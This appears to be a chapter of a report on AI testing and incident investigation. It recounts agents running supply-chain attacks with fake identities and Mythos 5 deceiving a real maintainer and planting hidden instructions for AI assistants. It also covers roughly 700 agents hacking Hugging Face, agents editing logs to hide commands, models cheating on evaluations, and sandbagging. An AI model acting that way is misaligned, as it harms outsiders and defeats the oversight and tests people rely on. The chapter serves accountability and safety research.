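An agent takes an unsanctioned action when it does something outside the scope its operators set. Testers usually give the agent an ordinary job with a forbidden shortcut available and count how often the agent takes it, as in the mock payroll test and Anthropic's Siren. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes similar tests of whether the model respects warnings and whether it leaves planted bait alone while it works on difficult hacking problems.

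AISI tested GPT-6 Astra in a different setting. The model was assigned to complete a cybersecurity evaluation, so hacking was part of the job, and AISI wanted to know whether it would attack anyone outside the evaluation. AISI had good reason to check. It disclosed that in July 2026, agents in one of its own evaluations took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs.

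For *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), AISI instead used Petri, a tool in which language models simulate the whole scenario. If the agent sends a command, a language model can write back what a real computer might have displayed. AISI also turned off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block this sort of activity, to see what the model would attempt without them.

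In UK AISI simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out a full supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did, though AISI gave GPT-5.5 a smaller set of tests. In a typical run, Astra chose an outside software project, wrote malicious code for it, and created fake identities to submit the code for review. Sometimes another fake account added a supportive comment. In some runs, Astra argued against security reviews that had correctly found a problem.

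Astra often asked for permission before it attacked. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and Astra sometimes treated this as permission, even when it had noted that no human wrote the reply. It also justified attacks by saying that they would do no harm or that no rule forbade them.

An operator who gives loose instructions shares the blame for what follows, so AISI checked whether clearer instructions would prevent the attacks. It stated more plainly that anything not on the list of targets was out of scope. In the ten scenarios most likely to produce an attack, full attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. Clear instructions therefore prevented most of the attacks, and anyone who runs an agent should write them. But the model still attacked in about 8% of these runs despite being told the limits. Few employers would think to tell a new employee not to invent people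 in order to slip malicious code into someone else's software.

AISI chose scenarios that might provoke an attack, so the 29.2% is not the chance that Astra will attack someone during ordinary work. Milder scenarios would have produced a lower number. AISI also acknowledged that Astra may have acted differently because it recognised the simulation. The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol is more useful than the number alone, since both models faced the same kind of scenario.

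Showing that a model rarely misbehaves takes many more runs than showing that it often does. If a model misbehaved in none of 50 runs, its true rate could still be almost 6%. At that rate, an agent that a company runs a thousand times a day could misbehave almost 60 times a day, although ordinary jobs offer fewer temptations than the test.

### Strength of safeguards

AISI ran both Astra tests with protections switched off, but the public gets these models with protections on. How much the protections help depends on how hard they are to bypass. To find out, testers use red teams, groups of people who attack a system to expose its weaknesses. AISI's red teams include subject specialists, who can tell whether an answer about a toxin would help a poisoner or only looks alarming.

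The simplest score is a refusal rate. Testers send a fixed set of forbidden requests, disguised in ways that have worked before, and record the percentage the model refuses. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Attackers can try again, however. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, someone who made ten attempts would succeed at least once about 59% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent. An attacker learns from failures, which raises the chance of success, while OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts that look risky, which lowers it. A refusal rate is therefore useful for comparing two versions of a product on the same requests, but it is a poor guide to how likely a determined attacker is to succeed.

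Red teams get closer to that by measuring effort. Experts work on a system until they find a universal jailbreak, and the testers record how long it took. AISI used this method to find its fortyfold difference between two models released six months apart. But the ratio alone doesn't show how long the stronger model took to break. If the weaker one took fifteen minutes, the stronger one took ten hours, which would put off a curious teenager but probably not a terrorist group. Testers should publish the hours, along with how skilled the experts were and what they knew about the system.

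Expert hours may become a less informative measure as attackers automate the work. In February 2026 AISI described an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. For automated attacks, testers need to report the cost of computing as well as the human time. If the person who finds a jailbreak posts it online, later attackers can use it without spending time finding their own.

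Open-weight models need different tests, because anyone who downloads a model can run it without the developer's filters and account checks. One remaining protection is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. AISI tested this on open-weight protein models and reported in October 2026 that it worked and was selective, but that someone might be able to undo it with further training. Testing only the original download could therefore make a model look safer than it is.

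A good safeguard score matters most when the underlying model is dangerous. It matters a great deal for GPT-6.2 Astra, but little for a model that couldn't hack even if people talked it into trying. The score must name the version tested, because OpenAI offers approved security users one that refuses fewer hacking requests. They need it because blocking every question about software flaws would also block the people who fix them. A red team should therefore measure how often a product refuses legitimate work, or a developer could get a perfect score by making the product refuse everything.

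### Harm to ordinary users

These harms can happen without an attacker. A lonely fourteen-year-old may talk to a chatbot every night and get replies that encourage her to hurt herself. A chatbot may agree with a man who believes that his neighbours are spying on him. Manipulation is another of these harms, for example when a chatbot uses false claims to change someone's vote.

Testers can't put a real child in danger to see what a chatbot will do, so they often use simulated users. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra lists tests of answers to users under 18, and mental health tests with "adversarial user simulations". In a test like this, software plays a person in distress and pushes the chatbot towards a harmful reply over a long conversation. Graders then mark what the chatbot wrote. The conversation needs to be long because a chatbot may handle one question about self-harm well and still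 give a harmful reply after two hundred messages.

Testers can also study real people where the risk is low. To measure persuasion, they can record people's opinions before and after a conversation and compare the change with that in people who talked about something else. AISI has run large experiments on persuasion and uses randomised trials to measure emotional dependence. It has also studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In April 2026 it reported that the wording of a user's message affects how sycophantic the reply is, so a test in which every simulated user asks neutral questions could miss sycophancy.

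Another AISI test, RealityTest, checks whether systems admit to being AI when someone asks. It covers five languages, in text and speech, and uses the ways real people try to find out.

AISI found that more than a third of UK citizens had used AI for emotional support or social interaction. This figure doesn't measure how many were harmed, and many probably enjoyed the company. But with so many users, even a very low failure rate may be too high. If one conversation in 100,000 went badly wrong, there would be a thousand such cases in a hundred million conversations, yet a test with a few hundred simulated users would probably find none.

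A chatbot can also score well and still serve its users badly. If it ended every conversation about sadness, it would never encourage self-harm, but it would leave people without help when they asked for it. The right answer also depends on the user. An adult may reasonably want a frank discussion of drugs that would be inappropriate for a twelve-year-old. Graders need to agree in advance on what a good reply looks like for each kind of user, which is harder than checking whether an agent obtained an administrator's password.

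### Which areas should a public body choose?

Government testers focus mostly on national security. AISI replaced "safety" in its name with "security" in 2025. It published roughly 40 blog posts in 2026 up to 26 October, and only two of them, the sycophancy study and RealityTest, were mainly about how chatbots treat their users. AISI published more of this work in late 2025, including studies of persuasion and of chatbots as a source of information for voters, and it has worked on AI-generated child abuse imagery. It still does far more work on hacking and misbehaving agents.

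There are good reasons for this. A pandemic or an attack on a power network could kill more people than any other danger on the list. Governments also have knowledge that private testers lack, as the National Cyber Security Centre's help with Zero Energy shows. And security is relatively uncontroversial. A government tester that ruled on which political answers were biased would soon anger much of the country, and might lose its reputation for neutrality in its other work.

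Critics want the testers to cover privacy, reliability and children's safety too. They can point out that a catastrophic biological attack with AI help is still a forecast, while ordinary people depend on chatbots now. They can argue that a publicly funded body should test for problems that affect most of the public, who will never defend a corporate network. Security testing could also mislead people about the whole product. A parent who hears that a government institute has tested a chatbot may assume the tests covered how it talks to children.

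Some of what the critics want, including some privacy checks, falls outside a tester's job. A tester can check whether an agent leaks confidential information, as the International Network's trials have done. But many people who worry about privacy want to know whether the company keeps their conversations and who can read them. An auditor would have to look at the company's records to find out, because no test of the model would show this.

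A body with limited staff could choose the remaining behaviours by severity, by whether buyers can judge the danger themselves, and by whether a workable test exists. Severity includes how many people might be harmed and whether the damage is reversible. Public testing adds little if buyers can judge a product well enough by trying it. Whether a test exists should count least, because a permanent body can develop new tests. If the body gave this criterion more weight, it would keep measuring whatever was easiest to measure.

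A public testing body could leave out reliability in ordinary office work without much loss. Most mistakes in a summary or a spreadsheet are annoying but correctable, and plenty of tests already exist. A buyer can also try the product on last month's documents and compare the results with what the staff produced. The body would have more reason to test for rare mistakes with grave results, such as a wrong dose of medicine, because a hospital might use a system for months before seeing one.

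On these criteria, a public testing body should include children's safety, even if its first results are rough. Unsafe chatbots would kill fewer children than a pandemic would kill people, but a child's suicide is irreversible. Parents can't easily judge a chatbot's safety themselves. They can try it for an evening, but they can't reproduce three months of its private conversations with an unhappy teenager. Tests with simulated users exist, although their results need to be checked against what happens to real young people.

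The best argument against testing chatbots for harm to teenagers is that spending another million pounds on biological testing instead might save more lives, if it reduced the chance of a pandemic even slightly. Nobody has measured whether it would. The argument is also weaker if another organisation can do the work. The Youth AI Safety Institute already concentrates on young users, so a public body could pay it to run the tests and publish the results, and keep its own hackers and biologists on their current work.

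## What happens when a test goes wrong, and who investigates?

Testing a dangerous AI system can itself do harm. In July 2026, agents under test at AISI and at OpenAI attacked people and companies that had nothing to do with the tests. AISI and OpenAI each investigated its own accident and then asked METR for an outside view, and METR could examine the accidents only because it was invited.

### The AISI incident

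AISI tested seven models in 122 runs to compare a new cyber range with an existing one. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, each agent worked inside a virtual machine that isolated it from AISI's other systems. But AISI had given the agents open internet access so they could download tools as a human attacker would, and had switched off the developers' cyber filters, as it usually did in hacking tests.

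Between 25 and 28 July, agents in ten of the runs took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Most of the 19 actions were part of one long effort by a single Mythos 5 agent.

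That agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project on GitHub, a website where programmers share and review software. It researched the project's maintainers, proposed a change containing the code, and created fake identities to press a maintainer into approving it. When another GitHub user called the change malicious, the agent denied it. It then replaced the code with a new malicious version while publicly claiming to have fixed an accidental mistake, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. It also sent messages and files to real people, and planted hidden instructions for any AI coding assistant that might read its proposal.

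People stopped it. The maintainer refused the change, and a member of the public who distrusted the code opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI acknowledged that several cases were close calls that depended on somebody being alert.

One agent also left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used them, so the 122 runs weren't fully independent.

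On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff found the malicious proposal, and within an hour of the alert they had stopped all the runs and isolated the machines. But the behaviour had started three days before the alert. AISI was monitoring its systems in general, but not the agents' actions as they worked. If the agent hadn't used Tor, AISI might have first learned of the attack from GitHub.

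AISI told GitHub, worked with it to remove what the agents had left behind, and contacted the people affected. It published its account on 4 August, a week after the alert. It found no real-world harm, though it accepted that some actions had a limited effect outside the test. The maintainer had also become part of a government experiment without agreeing to it.

### AISI's explanation, and what it changed

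AISI partly blamed its own choices. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task appear to have no permitted solution. AISI thought that nearly impossible tasks push models towards breaking rules, but some agents also broke rules when their instructions were correct. Nobody had told the agents not to attack outsiders or deceive people, because earlier models hadn't seemed to need those instructions. AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access when models were weaker, and admitted that it hadn't reconsidered quickly enough as they improved.

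AISI had some warning. On 21 July, four days before the first unsanctioned action, it published a post that reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Cheating on a test is very different from inventing people to deceive a stranger, but both involve an agent looking for methods its operators didn't intend.

AISI reasonably cautioned that it had seen a small number of events under unusual conditions and couldn't say how likely they were elsewhere. It was also unsure what the agent had believed. According to iTnews, the agent wrote in its reasoning that GitHub was probably "genuinely real", yet it appears to have concluded that the developers were part of the exercise. This uncertainty affects the remedy, because better information might stop an agent that mistakes a real person for a character in a test, but it won't stop one that knows the person is real and attacks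 anyway.

AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most of its testing around 1 October, after work with the National Cyber Security Centre. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that it had made the three changes it promised in August:

- **Internet controls.** AISI restricts what agents can reach, and staff must justify internet access for each test where they used to grant it by default.
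- **Live monitoring.** AISI watches tests as they run, so that it can flag or block an action outside the permitted scope.
- **Test design.** Designers assume that a capable model may exceed its instructions and limit in advance what it could do. They also check that the intended solution works.

The internet controls are probably the most dependable of these, because a blocked connection stays blocked whatever the agent believes. But a closed test may underestimate what a model could do for real attackers, who have internet access. AISI said it was trying to keep its tests as realistic as it could.

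AISI called this the first phase of the work, and it applies to "most" testing, not all. In August, AISI had also promised to audit past tests for similar behaviour that nobody had noticed. By 26 October, it had not posted about the results on its blog.

### Why did Mythos 5 attack?

In October, AISI ran experiments to examine the agent's beliefs again, described in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). An agent can only process a limited amount of text at once, so during long jobs software periodically replaces the record of its work with a summary. The researchers took a summary from just before the agent submitted its malicious code and added facts to it, such as that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. Then they let the model carry on in a simulation with no internet access. They also asked it direct questions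 about the same situation.

After about four additions, on average, Mythos 5 more often than not answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it went back to the job, it still attacked in every run the researchers observed, even with 16 additions. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. This is strong evidence that the model did not attack out of simple ignorance, because it could give the right answer from the same information.

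Järviniemi and colleagues think the cause was probably "motivated reasoning", in which the model reached whatever conclusion let it finish the task. Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained an instruction file for Anthropic's coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such a file. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification. Mythos 5 used them more than any other model tested, including less capable Anthropic models, so a lack of ability doesn't explain its use of them.

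All the invalid justifications supported the idea that the maintainer was simulated, and the researchers treated this as further evidence of bias. I find that point less convincing than the others because the maintainer was real, so an argument that the maintainer was real was more likely to be valid.

Other models did similar things. In 100 new simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in 8%. GPT-6 Astra did so in 32%, close to the figure AISI had published in September. Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3% and Opus 5.5 never did, but these newer models also recognised much more often that the exercise might be a test of their conduct. The researchers couldn't tell how much of the lower rates came from better behaviour.

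Their findings also apply to AISI's new monitoring. If a model wrongly concludes that its target is fake, a monitor that reads its reasoning may treat that conclusion as valid. Anthropic had reviewed an accident of its own involving Mythos 5 and concluded that, for this reason, its monitor, which checked transcripts afterwards, would probably not have flagged the behaviour. A monitor needs to compare the agent's actions with what its operators allowed.

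The researchers suspected that training had favoured finishing tasks over respecting limits, but they had too little information about Anthropic's training to test this properly. Anthropic, which does have that information, published its own analysis on the same day, 23 October, after the two organisations had shared findings. The organisation that ran the test and the company that made the model had therefore both explained the accident while AISI was still arranging for METR to see the transcripts.

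### The attack on Hugging Face

The OpenAI accident was larger. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a capture-the-flag test in which agents must reach the flag through a specified weakness in a piece of software. On 8 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents running on several models. The main model behind the attack was an internal prototype that the company never intended to release, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and datasets for others to use.

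*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the fullest outside account. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but they shared a service for installing software, and some of them worked out how to leave messages there. Many of these agents had tasks that were accidentally impossible because nobody could exploit the specified flaw. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board, mostly about how to cheat.

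Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But they believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and disqualify them, so they looked for ways to fool it. The investigators understood that OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so the agents could have submitted their flags and passed.

The agents went to Hugging Face mainly for clues about the scorer. One agent found working login credentials on the open internet on 10 July, and by the next afternoon agents were running their own code on the company's servers. About 700 agents took part. Of the 533 active on the message board during the attack, more than 90% joined in quickly. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. The agents joined because they thought it would help the other agents' research into cheating.

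OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own systems on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face on 20 July and told the public on 21 July, according to the timeline in *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*. It first noticed the activity eight days after the agents got into Hugging Face's servers. At AISI, the alert came three days after the first unsanctioned action.

### What METR could see, and what it couldn't

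Soon after OpenAI's disclosure, METR proposed that AI companies log such incidents and allow deeper investigation of the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR soon had a chance to try this at OpenAI, where its staff members Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, with Ryan Greenblatt of the nonprofit Redwood Research, spent six days over three visits between 29 July and 16 August.

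OpenAI gave the investigators the messages from the main board and about 1,300 full transcripts, including the reasoning each agent wrote as it worked. The investigators took no fee, though they used about $400,000 of free computing credits. OpenAI defined the period and the seven questions they could investigate. They could not examine earlier incidents in training, a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, or how OpenAI had investigated the problem and planned to fix it.

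OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, except for a general description of the terms. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others. They said that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

OpenAI's own report, published the same day, 26 August, drew on the investigators' work, so comparing the two reports can't show what OpenAI would have found alone. Earlier public accounts give a better sense of what the investigation added. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reported that people had previously thought one or two agents were responsible. According to The Decoder, OpenAI first said that the agents were trying to steal solutions to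 the test. The investigators found that they were mostly trying to understand the scorer, and that many already believed their tasks had no solution to steal.

In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, they also found that an agent had tampered with the evidence by making the record show a different command from the one it ran. All the cases they saw were small, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the scorer, not people. Still, investigators would have a hard time working out what went wrong in a test if agents could edit the record.

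The investigators acknowledged weaknesses in their work. Some of the agents' activity was missing from the data, and they didn't know why many agents had stopped at the same time on 12 July. They had too much text to read themselves, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents they described as "often-unreliable". They did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their scope.

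The return visits helped. For weeks the investigators thought "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in the messages, meant a stage of a project. On their third visit they learned that it was an agent's name, usually that of a leading organiser. To its credit, OpenAI had invited them back after they pointed out gaps in the data, but it could have refused.

According to a footnote in the report, the investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after the next accident, and this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction. They stood by their conclusions, and I have no reason to doubt them. But any investigators who need a company's invitation to investigate the next accident will feel the same pressure.

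### How air crash investigators do it

A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* objected to OpenAI's terms and asked for "NTSB-level access". The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is the US agency that investigates plane crashes and other serious transport accidents. The NTSB differs from the arrangement at OpenAI in several ways that a public testing body could learn from.

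The NTSB is separate from the regulator. Congress created it in 1967 inside the Department of Transportation and made it fully independent in a 1974 law. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which belongs to that department, writes the safety rules for aircraft and approves their designs. If the FAA investigated a crash, it would have to judge whether its own rules were too weak or its approval was a mistake. The NTSB has no such decisions to defend. It cannot make rules or ground an airline, and relies on publishing its findings and recommendations.

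The NTSB still needs the manufacturer's help, because nobody understands a Boeing aircraft as well as Boeing's engineers. So it makes companies "parties" to an investigation. Their technical staff help to collect and interpret the facts under the NTSB's direction, but lawyers and insurers cannot represent them. The companies may submit proposed conclusions, but the NTSB decides on the probable cause without them. The FAA also helps with the facts, but the law bars it from taking part in deciding the probable cause too.

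A party to an NTSB investigation can lose its privileges. In 2024, while the NTSB was investigating how a panel had blown out of an Alaska Airlines 737 in flight, Boeing gave reporters non-public information about the case. The NTSB responded by cutting off Boeing's access to the information the investigation was producing. It could risk losing Boeing's cooperation because it can legally compel a company to hand over records. OpenAI, by contrast, had power over the investigators. It admitted them, chose the questions and could have sent them home.

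The NTSB also keeps a public docket, a file of the facts behind each major investigation. It usually includes interviews, photographs, test results and data from the aircraft, so that outside engineers can check the NTSB's reasoning. The NTSB doesn't publish everything. The law keeps cockpit recordings private, for example, but lets it publish a written transcript of the relevant parts. An AI investigator could make a similar compromise by publishing agents' messages and reasoning but leaving out working attack methods. Thirty quotations from more than a thousand transcripts are too few for anyone to check an account of why the agents acted as they did.

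Finally, US law bars the NTSB's reports, including its conclusions about the cause, from being used as evidence in civil lawsuits for damages. This makes it less risky for a company to help find the cause. Victims can still sue, and they can use the investigators' separate factual reports. A similar rule for AI might ease METR's worry about discouraging companies, because being candid with investigators would carry less legal risk, though the rule would not protect companies from embarrassment.

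The NTSB investigates plane crashes, which are hard to hide. Outsiders may never learn that an AI agent attacked someone unless a company reports it, so an AI investigator would depend on incident-reporting laws. But AI investigators can put a model back into the same situation hundreds of times with one detail changed, as AISI did with its edited summaries. Crash investigators can't do this with a pilot who has died.

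### Should the tester also investigate?

Letting a testing body investigate failures itself has several advantages. It already has people who can spot what is odd in an agent's transcript, and such people are scarce. It may know the model from earlier tests. It can also turn an accident into a better test, as AISI did when it built 100 scenarios from one attack. A new investigation agency would need years to build the same skills and would compete with the testers for staff.

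A testing body has its own work to defend. Suppose it reports no sign of a dangerous behaviour in a model, and the model later shows that behaviour. Investigators have to ask whether the test was badly designed, whether the testers gave up too early, and whether the report led people to drop their precautions. A body that investigates itself might answer honestly, but the public couldn't be sure that it had.

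METR is already close to this position. It tested Mythos 5 in June 2026, before the model's release and about six weeks before the AISI incident (METR, 2026). AISI has asked METR to review that incident. The conflict of interest is mild, because METR gave the model 38 difficult software tasks to see whether it could automate research and did not vouch for its conduct. But a thorough reviewer would ask whether someone should have tested the model's conduct before release, and METR was one of the organisations that could have done so.

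Testers also need developers' goodwill. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had reached the internet and other systems during security tests, and blamed a mistake in an outside tester's set-up. Reuters reported that the company then paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models for several weeks. The pause was sensible, but it shows how easily a tester can lose its access. A tester that publishes a damning account of a developer's accident may worry that it won't get the next model. METR's review of part of Anthropic's August risk report had a similar weakness. Anthropic could have vetoed it, as Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR expected future work to have different terms.

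Some accidents also happen before a model reaches public testers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing finished models could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the danger arose earlier in development. Apollo wants outside testers to work inside companies with the same access as employees. It is trying to become such a tester, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but it is right about when the danger arose. An investigator would therefore need the power to examine systems that no public tester had seen.

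I think serious accidents should go to a separate investigator, and "serious" should include any in which an agent attacks people outside the company or the test. If the accident happened in a testing body's own test, that body should stop the agents, preserve the records and quickly publish a factual account, as AISI did. After that, it should help establish the facts but take no part in deciding the cause, like the FAA in a crash investigation. The investigator could borrow experts from testing bodies, provided those experts hadn't worked on the model.

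The testing body can investigate smaller failures itself, such as an agent trying a forbidden route and getting nowhere, and publish what it finds. A separate agency would be too slow and expensive for these, but it would probably still have enough serious cases to investigate. Even before the AISI incident became public, METR had documented dozens of incidents, across all the major AI companies, in which agents acted against their developers' or users' intentions.

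## How far can the results be trusted?

Test results can understate a model's abilities if it runs out of computing time, or overstate them if it cheats without being caught. Chance also affects the results, because testers can do only a limited number of runs.

### Too little computing time

Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Testers usually cap the number of tokens an agent may use on each task, because tokens cost money. An agent that reaches the cap has to stop, and the tester records a failure even if the agent was one command away from success.

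AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that these caps hide a lot of ability. Models solved about 8% of AISI's short hacking tasks only when the cap was at least 10 million tokens. No model finished The Last Ones, the 32-step cyber range, with a budget below 30 million. A tester who stopped every run at 20 million would have correctly reported that no model had finished it.

The cap on tokens per task can change a headline figure severalfold. AISI estimates how long a hacking task can be, in hours of a skilled person's time, before a model's success rate falls below 80%. For the best models, that length was roughly 2 hours with a cap of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with a cap of 50 million.

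A low token cap cuts off the longest tasks, which most resemble a real attack, because the tokens an agent needs rise roughly in proportion to the time a person would need. AISI estimates that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour's work takes millions and a week's work takes billions. Newer models also gain more from a bigger token budget than older ones. Among models from the past year, AISI's trend in task length was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A minister who saw only the low-budget results would underestimate both what models can do and how fast they are improving.

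In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) checked whether the same thing happens outside hacking. They ran six models on five benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge, with token caps ten to a thousand times the usual. Agents could submit up to 999 answers to a task, and in half the runs they saw each answer's score.

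More tokens helped a great deal in advanced mathematics and some software tasks, but little in medical conversations, where every model's performance levelled off within its usual token budget. AISI thinks extra computing helps most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running a program to see whether it crashes. Hacking allows this kind of checking, since an agent that tries a password finds out at once whether it works.

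A generous budget can mislead too. A model that has hundreds of guesses and a grader to confirm the correct one gets help that few real users could provide. The right budget also depends on who the tester is worried about, because a teenager with $50 can't buy as much computing as a government. McFadyen and colleagues therefore want testers to publish the score at each budget instead of a single number, and to compare models only at equal budgets. If the score is still rising when the tokens run out, it is a lower limit on what the model can do. AISI now tests at several budgets and is trying to find the smallest one beyond which a model doesn't solve harder tasks.

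Even the largest budget doesn't guarantee good elicitation. McFadyen and colleagues deliberately used simple techniques that suit any model, so someone who tailored the tools and prompts to one model might get more out of it. A tester can't prove that no better method exists, but it can report what it tried and how much each attempt added, so that readers can see whether the improvements had stopped.

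### Cheating

Some high scores don't reflect the ability the tester meant to measure. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as reaching a goal by an action that is outside the task's scope or against its rules. All five models in the study tried to cheat in hacking tests without being prompted to. Each model made 475 runs, and the share with an attempt ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). An automated monitor found these attempts and may have missed others, but an attempt raises a score only if it succeeds.

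The models searched the web for solutions, attacked machines that weren't targets, and probed the testing software for the answer. One test accidentally had no solution. The model kept trying, and eventually ran code on an outside internet service in an attempt to get into AISI's own testing systems. AISI's defences held, but less carefully built ones might not have.

Hamin and Edelman of CAISI searched the centre's old transcripts for successful cheating and published the results in late 2025. On one set of hacking exercises, at least 0.3% of runs reached the solution by cheating, with models looking up answers and walkthroughs online. On another set, where models had to exploit a particular flaw, at least 4.8% did. Some models instead flooded the server until it crashed, and the automatic scorer counted that as a success.

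METR had a much worse problem with GPT-5.6 Sol. It was trying to estimate the length of software task that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one case it hid code in its submissions that revealed how the task's secret checks worked. METR (2026) published three estimates, depending on how it treated the cheating:

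| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated task length | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | – |

METR considered none of these robust. Counting a cheat as a failure may be too harsh, because the model might have solved the task honestly if it hadn't found a loophole. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Excluding the runs removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why that interval extends to more than a year of round-the-clock work. METR still concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, but it relied on scores supplied by OpenAI and on the general trend. The conclusion was sensible, but the test added little independent evidence for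 it.

Whether a cheat should count depends on what the tester wants to know. An agent that looks up a published attack can still use it on a hospital, so the cheat should count if the tester wants to know what harm the agent could do. But if the tester wants to know how skilled the agent is, or whether it is more skilled than another, the tester has to exclude looked-up answers. A public testing body could publish the score with and without them, along with the number of runs affected.

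Testers can't find out whether a model cheated just by asking it. AISI found that models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and often didn't mention it in their reasoning. So its staff read transcripts for all the capability results it publishes, and to the best of their knowledge, none of those scores came from cheating. But nobody knows how many cases the readers missed, and careful reading takes time that testers rarely have just before a release.

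### Why keep the tests secret?

A leaked test can raise a model's score even if the developer follows every rule. Developers train models on enormous amounts of text from the internet, and if that text includes the test and its answers, the model may memorise them. Developers can also train a model on similar questions until its score has improved more than its ability. In *AI Evaluation Authorities*, Chadda, McGregor and colleagues (2024) explain this with Goodhart's law, which holds that a measurement stops being reliable once people start aiming for a good score on it.

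One proposal is an "evaluation authority", a trusted organisation that tests developers' systems on data the developers never see. It publishes only broad findings, so developers can't train on the specific questions and have to fix the general weakness instead. The proposal includes a small working example, which tests how well language models pick out people's names in different languages.

In CAISI's results, DeepSeek V4 Pro did better against its American rivals on the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen than on CAISI's, some of which were private. One would expect this if developers were training models to do well on public tests, but it doesn't prove that DeepSeek did so, because the two sets of benchmarks covered different skills.

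Testers still rely heavily on public material. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how nine members of the International Network tested agents on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Of the 158 tasks, Kenya wrote ten for the exercise, and the rest came from public collections, often with changes. The tasks were good enough for comparing test methods, which was the aim, but they would be a poor basis for telling the public that a model is safe, since any developer could have trained on the originals.

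Keeping a test secret also protects it less each time it is used. A standard AI textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, which Chadda and colleagues quote, advises researchers to lock the test data away until the end, and to get a completely new set if they dislike the result and want to try again. Each score gives the developer a little information, so a developer that can resubmit a model often enough can keep the changes that raised the score and fit the model to the test without seeing a question. The questions themselves can also leak. Most closed models run on computers that the developer controls, so the tester has to send the questions there, and after the first test they may no longer be secret.

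The safest test is therefore one that is used only once, but making a new test each time takes a lot of work. AISI spent five months on Zero Energy. New tests also make it hard to compare this year's models with last year's. Item response theory, the method from school examinations that CAISI used for DeepSeek V4 Pro, can put results from different tests on one scale if the tests share some tasks. A testing body could keep a core of secret tasks for a year or two and replace part of it each time.

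Keeping tests secret protects them but also hides their flaws. Some of AISI's instructions in July 2026 wrongly implied that a task had no permitted solution, and no outsider could have noticed such a mistake without seeing the instructions. If a body published its tests after retiring them, outsiders could check the old results and judge how much to trust the new ones.

### Models that notice the test

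A pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

Whether a model knows it is being tested matters less for capability tests. The tester wants the model's best effort, and knowing about the test doesn't give the model abilities it lacks. If a model takes control of a well-defended network, it has the ability to do so, whether or not it believed the network was real. A model could still do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In December 2025, AISI published an evaluation of ten ways to detect sandbagging.

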